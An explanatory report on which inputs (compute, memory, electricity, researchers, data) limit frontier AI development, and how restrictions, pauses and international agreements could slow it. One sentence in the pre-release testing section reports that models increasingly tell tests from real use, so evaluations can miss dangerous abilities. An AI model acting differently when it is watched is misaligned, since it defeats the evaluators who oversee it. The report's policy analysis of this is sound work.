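# Bottlenecks and points of intervention in AI development and deployment

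## From AI research to deployment: the stages and what each one needs

Advanced AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. Developers need researchers, methods, data, specialised chips, electricity and a great deal of money to build one, and they need customers who trust it and governments that allow it in order to sell it. Different people control these inputs, so anyone who wants to make AI development safer can act at different points, such as chip manufacturing, investment, the publication of research or the release of the finished product.

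Few companies work at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2025, the five with the most computing power were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates what AI companies spend and build. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and all five together probably used less than half.

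### One model, from experiment to everyday use

Work on a model like GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to test ideas, generate artificial training data, and train larger models that are never released. All this takes a lot of computing power, or "compute". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. They also measure dollars rather than calculations, and the two can differ because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

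GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Yet the whole effort probably used more, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, because OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At this stage the company decides how to allocate its chips, while researchers control their own labour and can take it elsewhere. Their findings can also reach rivals. In principle, a rival that already knows which experiments succeeded can avoid much of the spending, though Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this, since MiniMax's spending fits the pattern but Z.ai's does not.

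Developers next need data. They gather text, images and code from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and pay workers to label examples. Publishers and website owners have some control over this stage, as do legislators through copyright and privacy law. Their control is limited because data is easy to copy and, as CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, notes, its quality and content are hard to measure.

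Training turns the data into a model. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm measures the errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A run of that size can draw hundreds of megawatts, so the electricity supplier can also limit it. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with human feedback and with tasks whose answers a computer can check. It needs less compute and more human labour,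 and it has recently accounted for a growing share of the gains in capability.

Who controls the chips depends on the company. Anthropic rents them from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy access to its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers may put their own computing needs first. It has begun leasing its own data centres, partly for that reason.

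Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Testing needs skilled people, time and access to the model, and the developer controls that access. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage such risks. Most of this risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities.

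The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Most frontier companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

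Inference is the stage at which the finished model answers questions. It used to cost little compared with training, but newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, so they need far more compute for each answer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Z.ai, which had few paying customers, spent about 3% of its budget on inference in the first half of that year.

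At this stage, customers' payments help finance the next model. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. By the third quarter, its spending on compute and infrastructure had reached nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Anthropic therefore relies on the companies that rent it chips for much of its income as well.

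### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time as researchers find better methods and better data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" because part of the gain comes from data. The rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

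The width of that range matters for policy because some laws have rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, in two years it will be about 1.1 × 10^25, still just above the threshold. If it falls sixtyfold each year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^22, or about 1/360 of the threshold. Legislators would have time to revise the threshold at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the rule would be out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

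*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If that is right, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from bigger budgets, and someone with a small cluster of chips sees smaller gains than the headline rates.

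Running a model gets cheaper as well. The price of achieving a given score on standard tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Cheaper hardware and competition explain some of this, and better methods account for the rest, roughly a threefold fall each year.

### Where the question came from

Computer scientists have long divided AI into inputs, but Ben Buchanan brought the idea into policy in 2020 with *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. As Buchanan put it, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion learned parameters that OpenAI had trained on about 540 gigabytes of filtered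 text. A companion CSET article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, complained that policymakers talked endlessly about data and algorithms but treated computing power as a boring commodity. That complaint is now dated, since OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

Buchanan was writing about national competition. The best-known early survey of ways to use the inputs to hold AI back is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December 2022, in which Grace asked why people who feared the technology so rarely considered slowing it. By "slowing" she meant reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was good reason to think them safe. Her methods involved most of the groups that control an input. Researchers, funders and chip makers could be persuaded, paid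 or shamed into no longer helping. Governments could restrict the production and trade of chips, and sellers could decline to sell. Journals could verify a result and announce that it existed without printing the details, much as physicists kept nuclear research from Germany in the 1940s. Public stigma could influence all of these groups at once. Grace did not claim that any particular method would succeed. Her first guess on whether to try something of this kind was a strong "probably", and she complained that people had dismissed all such methods without much thought.

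A few months later, *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) rearranged and extended the list. One part sorted interventions by the input a company would lose: compute, data, outside research, talent, or AI tools for doing research. Another sorted them by who could act, listing export controls, liability law and visas under the US government, and pauses and publication policy under the companies. Stein-Perlman called the list underdeveloped and did not endorse everything on it.

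### Bottlenecks, levers and points of intervention

Lists of this kind show what people could do, but not whether it would change the pace of AI development or deployment. To judge that, it helps to distinguish bottlenecks, levers and points of intervention. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits development, so that more of the other inputs adds little. A lever is an input or stage that somebody can restrict, open up or attach conditions to. A point of intervention is the place between research and use where they do so.

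A bottleneck is not always a point where governments can intervene. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the inventors of the transformer worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Earlier researchers arguably lacked the idea, which no government could have rationed because nobody had it before 2017.

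The decision to publish a model's weights is the reverse case, a strong point of intervention on use but hardly a bottleneck. Copies of the weights are not scarce, since copying a file costs almost nothing, and a company that keeps its weights private can train its next model just as fast. But the decision determines whether strangers can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

The point of intervention matters because several companies can handle the same input. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A rule applied to chip purchases would bind SpaceX, while one applied to model training would bind Anthropic. Both rules would use compute as the means of intervention, but they would produce different records.

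### Four purposes, and why they call for different levers

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement, and they include changes to the overall pace of AI in allocation. Pace should be a separate category, because scarcity matters most when the purpose is to change it. An intervention may then aim to see what companies are building, steer them towards safer work, slow them down, or deny the technology to particular actors.

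Monitoring AI development requires something measurable and someone with a duty to report it, but it doesn't require a shortage of any input. Large training runs are the obvious thing to report, but by Denain and Wu's figures, reports on final runs alone would omit most research spending. Their best source was the accounts that stock-market law required MiniMax and Z.ai to disclose before selling shares in Hong Kong. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to press for more disclosure of this kind, since Anthropic's filing does not show how much it pays each of its cloud suppliers or earns through each. Such rules do little to slow companies down, but they can still be used for monitoring.

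Useful ways to steer AI development often involve loosening a constraint. Academic researchers struggle to get enough compute for serious work on frontier models, so giving chips to a university safety group can change what people study without taking anything away from a company. Funders can also change what people study by providing money, and a frontier company can do so almost immediately by reassigning its own chips.

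Slowing AI development is much harder, because developers can replace a restricted input with others. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, that gives fifteenfold annual progress. A policy that froze training compute would still leave progress of threefold a year, or possibly less if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that better methods depend on growing compute budgets. How much a limit on chips could achieve depends largely on whether that claim is correct. Restricting an input that is easier to replace would achieve less. For instance, a company that loses access to some of its human-written text can generate more text itself.

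Denial depends on whether anyone can shut a particular actor out, regardless of the general pace. Chips suit this purpose because a seller can refuse to ship them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. But a company without many chips can still use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of somebody else's stronger "teacher" model. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Controls on chips help less against distillation than checks on who is using the product.

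The purposes can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine it, but it also gives everyone access, so no one can be denied it. A journal that kept its methods secret, as Grace imagined, might slow the spread of dangerous techniques, but it would also leave regulators and outside scientists knowing less about what the companies can do.

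## How to find which input is limiting development

To find what is holding back a company that develops AI, outsiders can look for signs in queues, prices and idle equipment. A list of what the company wants is little help, because it would like more of almost everything. Outsiders can then ask what the company would buy with one more dollar, and what would hold it back next if the shortage ended.

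### Signs of a shortage

Long waits for chips or for a connection to the electricity grid are a sign that buyers want more than sellers can supply at the current price. They can exaggerate the shortage, though, because buyers who fear a long wait may order from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders later.

Rising prices for an input are also evidence that it is limiting development. Long-term contracts can hide these increases, because a company that signed two years ago still pays the old price. A high price also doesn't show which buyers go without. If AI companies outbid everyone else for an input, the shortage falls mainly on other industries.

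Idle equipment often helps identify the limiting input, because it shows which inputs are not the bottleneck. Chips in a warehouse with no powered building to put them in suggest a shortage of electricity or construction. A finished building with empty racks suggests a shortage of chips, and researchers who wait days for time on a cluster suggest a shortage of compute. However, some idleness is normal, especially during experiments.

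### What one more dollar would buy

A company that can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price should adjust its budget until the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that each input's share of research spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company gets 1% more of that input. A company that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and a third on researchers would therefore gain about twice as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more staff. If managers misjudge an input's value, its share still indicates what they believe that value to be.

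When a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants, its spending understates how much it needs that input. This happens with chips, for example, if a supplier will sell the company only 10,000 of them. So if managers would spend all of their next dollar on one input, they probably can't get enough of it at the current price.

Comparing how many AI chips each input can support shows which input would limit development next. For example, a company might have enough memory to run 100,000 chips, enough electricity for 110,000 and enough building space for 150,000. Ending the memory shortage would let it run 10% more chips before electricity became the limit. A regulation that cut its building space by a fifth, to enough for 120,000 chips, would not reduce the number it could run, because memory and electricity already limit it to fewer than that.

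### When one input can replace another

The data-centre example assumes that nothing can replace memory or electricity. In research, however, researchers' time can replace some compute. A team with less compute can spend more time designing its experiments carefully, running them on smaller models, or stopping the unpromising ones early.

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like this one:

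Y = [0.5·L^r + 0.5·K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, L is the number of researchers and K is the amount of compute. L and K both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when r is below zero, which means substitution is hard, and substitutes when r is above zero. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which puts the dividing line at σ = 1.

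If compute is halved and r = −1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so output is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Quadrupling the researchers then reduces the sum to 1.125 and raises output only to 0.89. With r = 0.5, halving compute lowers output to 0.73, and quadrupling the researchers then raises it to 1.83.

| | Hard to substitute (r = −1) | Dividing line (r = 0) | Easy to substitute (r = 0.5) |
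|---|---|---|---|
| Compute halved | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Compute halved, researchers quadrupled | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Compute halved, unlimited researchers | approaches 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In the first row, output falls by about 30% in every case, so someone who restricts compute can learn little from the early effects about how well the restriction will last. The cases differ as the company hires. In the hard case, even an unlimited number of researchers could only bring output back towards its starting level. In the easy case, 67% more researchers would restore it completely. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, staff numbers quadruple in 15 months to two years.

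Each further cut of the same percentage also has a larger effect on output than the one before if substitution is hard, and a smaller effect if it is easy. Before the restriction, a 1% change in compute changes output by 0.5%. After compute is halved, the same 1% change alters output by 0.67% if substitution is hard but only 0.41% if it is easy.

A restriction can slow development even if output rises afterward. If the company would have quadrupled its researchers anyway, its output without the restriction would have reached 1.6 in the hard case and 2.25 in the easy one. The restriction reduces its output by 44% in the hard case and 19% in the easy one. A policymaker who compared output only with its level before the restriction would think the restriction had failed in the easy case.

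The formula covers only the search for better methods. Less compute also means smaller training runs, which extra researchers can offset only by finding methods that need less compute. When AI systems do the research, the supply of research labor also depends on compute. If they did all the research, halving a company's total compute would halve both inputs, and output would fall by half whatever the value of r.

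### Can researchers replace compute in AI research?

Economists have tried to estimate σ for AI research mainly to learn whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate for frontier companies. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year: OpenAI from 2016, Google DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each observation, it estimates staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute spent on research.

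The method relies on changes in relative prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace employees with compute should shift strongly towards compute. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, for instance, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, depends heavily on how compute is measured. When compute is measured as the total amount of calculation, the estimate is 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. When compute is measured as the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no number of extra researchers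 could make up for a missing experiment.

The contradiction comes from measuring compute in different units. The price of a calculation fell steeply while wages did not, and companies bought far more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for labor. But models grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. Which reading is right depends largely on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by testing it in a small one.

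Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. It falls to 0.89 when they change how they price compute, in effect counting better algorithms as a further price cut. They call that result qualitatively similar, even though it is below the dividing line of 1.

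In the worked example, where compute is halved and the number of researchers is quadrupled, output is 1.93 if σ is 2.58, 1.33 if σ is 0.89, and 0.5 if σ is zero. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with output nearly doubling or falling by half.

The method also assumes that companies can freely buy compute and labor at market prices. Anthropic gets compute from Amazon, which is also one of its investors, so it may not pay the market price. Staff at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, whose value has changed enormously. A company that doubles its staff every year may run out of people to train and manage new hires while it can still afford their salaries.

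*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues against the view that frontier experiments are essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. The argument is weaker if much of the measured progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale, because bigger compute budgets may then have kept progress steady while experiments became scarcer. Epoch AI considers this dependence on scale a compute bottleneck in its own right.

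Forethought also calculated how fast AI software could improve with today's compute and unlimited researchers. In the formula above, this ceiling is twice the current speed at r = −1, about 32 times at r = −0.2, and about 1,000 times at r = −0.1. Estimates from other industries put r between −1.2 and −0.15. For US manufacturing it is about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly six times the current speed. Forethought considers such low ceilings implausible for AI and favours a value between −0.2 and 0, partly because companies find new ways of working when one input becomes abundant, which makes substitution easier over time. If so, a compute restriction would become less effective over the years.

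That preferred range is a judgement, and Forethought's own interviews don't fit it well. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, limited by the time experiments take. If we treat those guesses as ceilings, they imply values of r from −1 to about −0.23, so substitution would be harder than Forethought expects. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

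Evidence on individual discoveries suggests that developing an idea takes far less compute than checking that it works at full scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the study, researchers had developed around half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that frontier companies use by the tens of thousands. A limit on compute might therefore delay the use of many new ideas in the largest models without preventing researchers from developing them.

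Another approach uses spending figures. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier companies, with a central estimate of two-thirds. They also assume that substitution is at the dividing line, r = 0. With compute weighted at two-thirds, quadrupling the number of researchers exactly offsets halving compute. But this calculation assumes a value for r, which Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. To measure it, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They concede that tests at frontier scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

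A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest a cheap alternative to experiments, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Under the formula, the inputs are complements if the product of the first two answers is less than the third, and substitutes if it is greater. With r = −1, doubling either input alone raises output to 1.33, and 1.33 times 1.33 is 1.78, less than the 2 that comes from doubling both, so the inputs are complements. With r = 0.5 the product is 2.12, so they are substitutes. The managers' answers would still be guesses, though by people who allocate chips and staff every week.

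If better methods do depend on compute, restricting it could have a large effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 modelling study, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of that length. For now, a policymaker who restricts compute should expect some slowing but not count on a particular amount. It would then be useful to watch whether companies keep discovering better methods with smaller experiments.

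### Which input was the bottleneck in 2026?

In 2026, people who follow the industry named chips, memory, electricity, construction and money in turn as the bottleneck. Memory figures are a good test of whether the bottleneck really moved, because phones and computers use the same kinds of memory chips as AI servers. The main kinds are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off.

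The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for both (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). AI companies get their supply first. Memory prices were still rising in December 2026, and IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Phone makers shipped 22% fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a record fall that IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to memory costs. Cheap phones are the most affected, and IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

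These figures show that memory is scarce, but not that the scarcity limits AI development. Phone sales don't measure how many AI servers went unbuilt. Phone makers and their customers bear much of the shortage, and IDC expects most new capacity to go to AI and other servers first. For an AI company with a supply agreement, the main effect may be higher costs rather than fewer servers.

AI companies can't keep taking memory from other buyers for long. If they already have half of the capacity, they can at most double their share until manufacturers build more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. If AI's demand for memory grew as fast, it would absorb the other half in that time. Demand may well grow more slowly, since newer chips don't need more memory in exact proportion to their speed,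 but IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028.

Commentators' attention moved away from memory, but the shortage continued. If the bottleneck had moved from memory to something else during 2026, memory prices should have stopped rising. Instead, the outlook for later years got worse. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, forecast a steeper fall for 2026 than the 14% IDC had forecast in December. Between the two forecasts, IDC also cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. The analysts quoted in Hunt (2026), *Think PC prices are bad now?*, expect no rebound in computer sales even if AI slows down.

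Several of the named bottlenecks are also connected. An AI chip is useless without memory, so a shortage of memory can look like a shortage of finished chips. More expensive memory also raises the cost of each server, so the same budget buys fewer servers and the company appears short of money, a problem that cautious lenders can make worse. Each company also plans its purchases of different inputs together. One that can't get enough memory before 2028 has little reason to pay for electricity it couldn't use, so it may have no spare electricity when the memory arrives.

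Which input is limiting also depends on the company and the date. A company that rents its chips may be waiting for its suppliers, while one with its own data centres may be waiting for a grid connection. Chips and memory determine how much computing capacity a company can switch on this month. Electricity and construction determine how much it can add over the next few years, and money determines how much it can order now for delivery in that period. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the possible constraints on future compute growth, which is compatible with a memory shortage now.

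Looking at how companies spend each additional dollar gives a clearer answer. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen much faster than staff numbers at frontier companies had been growing. Some of that compute serves customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate research. But it suggests that companies want compute more than any other input, and that several of the inputs to compute are scarce at the same time. If so, extra memory alone would speed up development only until electricity, buildings or money ran short. If memory prices fell and companies still had chips waiting for a grid connection, that would be good evidence that electricity had become the bottleneck.

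## How to judge whether a bottleneck can be used for safety

An input can limit AI development without giving anyone a practical way to make it safer. To use a shortage of chips, for example, a government would have to be able to find the chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers. It would also need to know which work the restriction would stop, what developers would use instead, who would fall behind, what else the restriction would harm and whether it could be reversed later.

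### Finding, withholding and counting an input

Sastry and colleagues look for four properties in an input: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentrated supply.

An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who has it. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. The cluster's servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, which an electricity supplier could hardly overlook. But a data centre can be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and outsiders who can see the building still can't tell whether customers are using it to train a model or host websites.

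An input is excludable if whoever controls it can keep a particular person from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, but nobody can take back a published method. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

An input is quantifiable if a rule can specify an amount and an inspector can check it. Chips, for example, have known speeds, but there is no such measure of researchers' ability. Stand-ins such as citation counts vary between fields and favour older researchers.

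Supply is concentrated when a few companies dominate it and newcomers can't quickly replace them. A regulator then needs the cooperation of only those few companies. The supply of data isn't concentrated, because anyone can collect text from the internet.

Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs, and the finished model, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Finished model |
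|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements from early 2024, not measurements. The finished model is unusual because few companies can produce one at the frontier, but copies are hard to trace.

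The four properties help a government judge whether it could enforce a rule, but not whether the rule would do any good. For example, a city's buses would score well on all four, but regulating them would not make AI safer.

### Does the restriction hit dangerous work?

A restriction is selective if it falls harder on dangerous work than on harmless or protective work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) argues that a ban on new data centres is not very selective, because it limits the everyday use of AI as much as the development of stronger models. It would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

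Limits on training compute are more selective, but they can miss small models with dangerous uses. AlphaFold 2 needed fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A system for designing viruses might need as little. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this by requiring reports on most models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations, but setting the threshold at 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would have covered the same biological models, but also many harmless ones.

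Restricting a bottleneck can also hinder protective work. If a government capped annual chip production, prices would rise, and the buyers who already struggle to afford chips would suffer most, including many of the academics who study AI safety.

The design of a pause can matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, lists a temporary halt to improving frontier models as the first of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares that version with one in which companies move their research compute to safety work. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed in the first version and at more than twice its usual speed in the second. Gan assumed these speeds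 and didn't measure them, but the direction is plausible, because safety researchers would make much less progress during a halt if they couldn't run experiments.

### What developers use instead, and where the work goes

A restriction weakens over time through substitution and through leakage, which moves the work to a place or actor the rule doesn't cover. Buyers who can't get controlled chips legally may smuggle them, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones. Over a longer period, they may also build their own supply chain, and the government that imposed the restriction can then no longer use it to limit them.

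A company can also evade a rule without moving anything. If the rule limits research compute, the company might split itself into several firms or label some of its experiments as inference. Its reported research compute would fall while its actual research continued. Calero suggests that inspectors subtract the compute used for customers from the total compute the company owns, and compare the result with the research compute it reports. This would catch careless mislabelling, but not a company that also lied about its customers.

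It is usually most useful to estimate how long a restriction would last before substitution and leakage undid it. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple estimate. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, an evader with 10% of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would do so in about four and a half years.

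Those times depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, an evader with 10% of the compute would catch up in seven to ten months. But followers in those years could learn from new frontier models, and a pause would stop new ones from appearing. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Two years may therefore be closer to the truth than seven months, though a government would be unwise to rely on having that long.

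### Who is slowed?

Restrictions often constrain the leader first. If every company faces the same cap on research compute, only the largest companies reach it, and smaller ones can catch up. That may be acceptable within one country, where the government can apply its safety rules to all of them. Between countries, the leader may lose its place to a less careful rival.

A lead can last longer than its size suggests. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries, and that source runs out as the gap closes. In the same model, some domestic rules that make the leader's own AI safer raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems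 of its own. The numbers describe a scenario that Gan built partly on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the model can show how such rules might raise global risk but not how likely that is.

Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Many people conclude that no country will hold back unless its rivals are forced to, and they often compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

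In Carlsmith's example, two countries can rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One government believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if its own country rushes and gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Whether holding back is worthwhile also depends on how much the government values each surviving world. Suppose it gives extinction a value of 0, a world led by its own country 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared world 0.75. If both countries rush, suppose each has an even chance of finishing first and only the winner's system determines the risk. The government's expected results are then:

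| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |

The government does better by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or rushing. If the rival reasons in the same way, it is stable for both to hold back or for both to rush, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, the government should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that the rival will. Politicians who insist that the rival is certain to race can therefore help cause a race.

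The result rests on several assumptions, and some are easy to overturn:

- The government must believe that its own AI is dangerous. If it puts the risk of rushing alone below about 32%, it should rush even when the rival holds back. Carlsmith notes that a government which thinks the danger imaginary may rush whatever anyone else does.
- Holding back must work. If mutual restraint leaves the risk above a third, it is no longer worth giving up the lead.
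- A world led by the rival must be clearly better than extinction. If the shared world is always worth the average of the two national ones, restraint is stable only when the rival's world is worth more than about 0.11. A government that regards defeat as no better than death will rush.
- The risks must not pile up. If both countries rush and either system can cause extinction independently, the risk is 80%. Rushing against a racing rival is then worth only 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back, so restraint becomes the best choice in every case.

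Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing. Gan's model of agreements adds secret research and costly inspections. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up with the paused leader faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in, which leaves the leader less time to respond. In the main example, inspections stop being worth their cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

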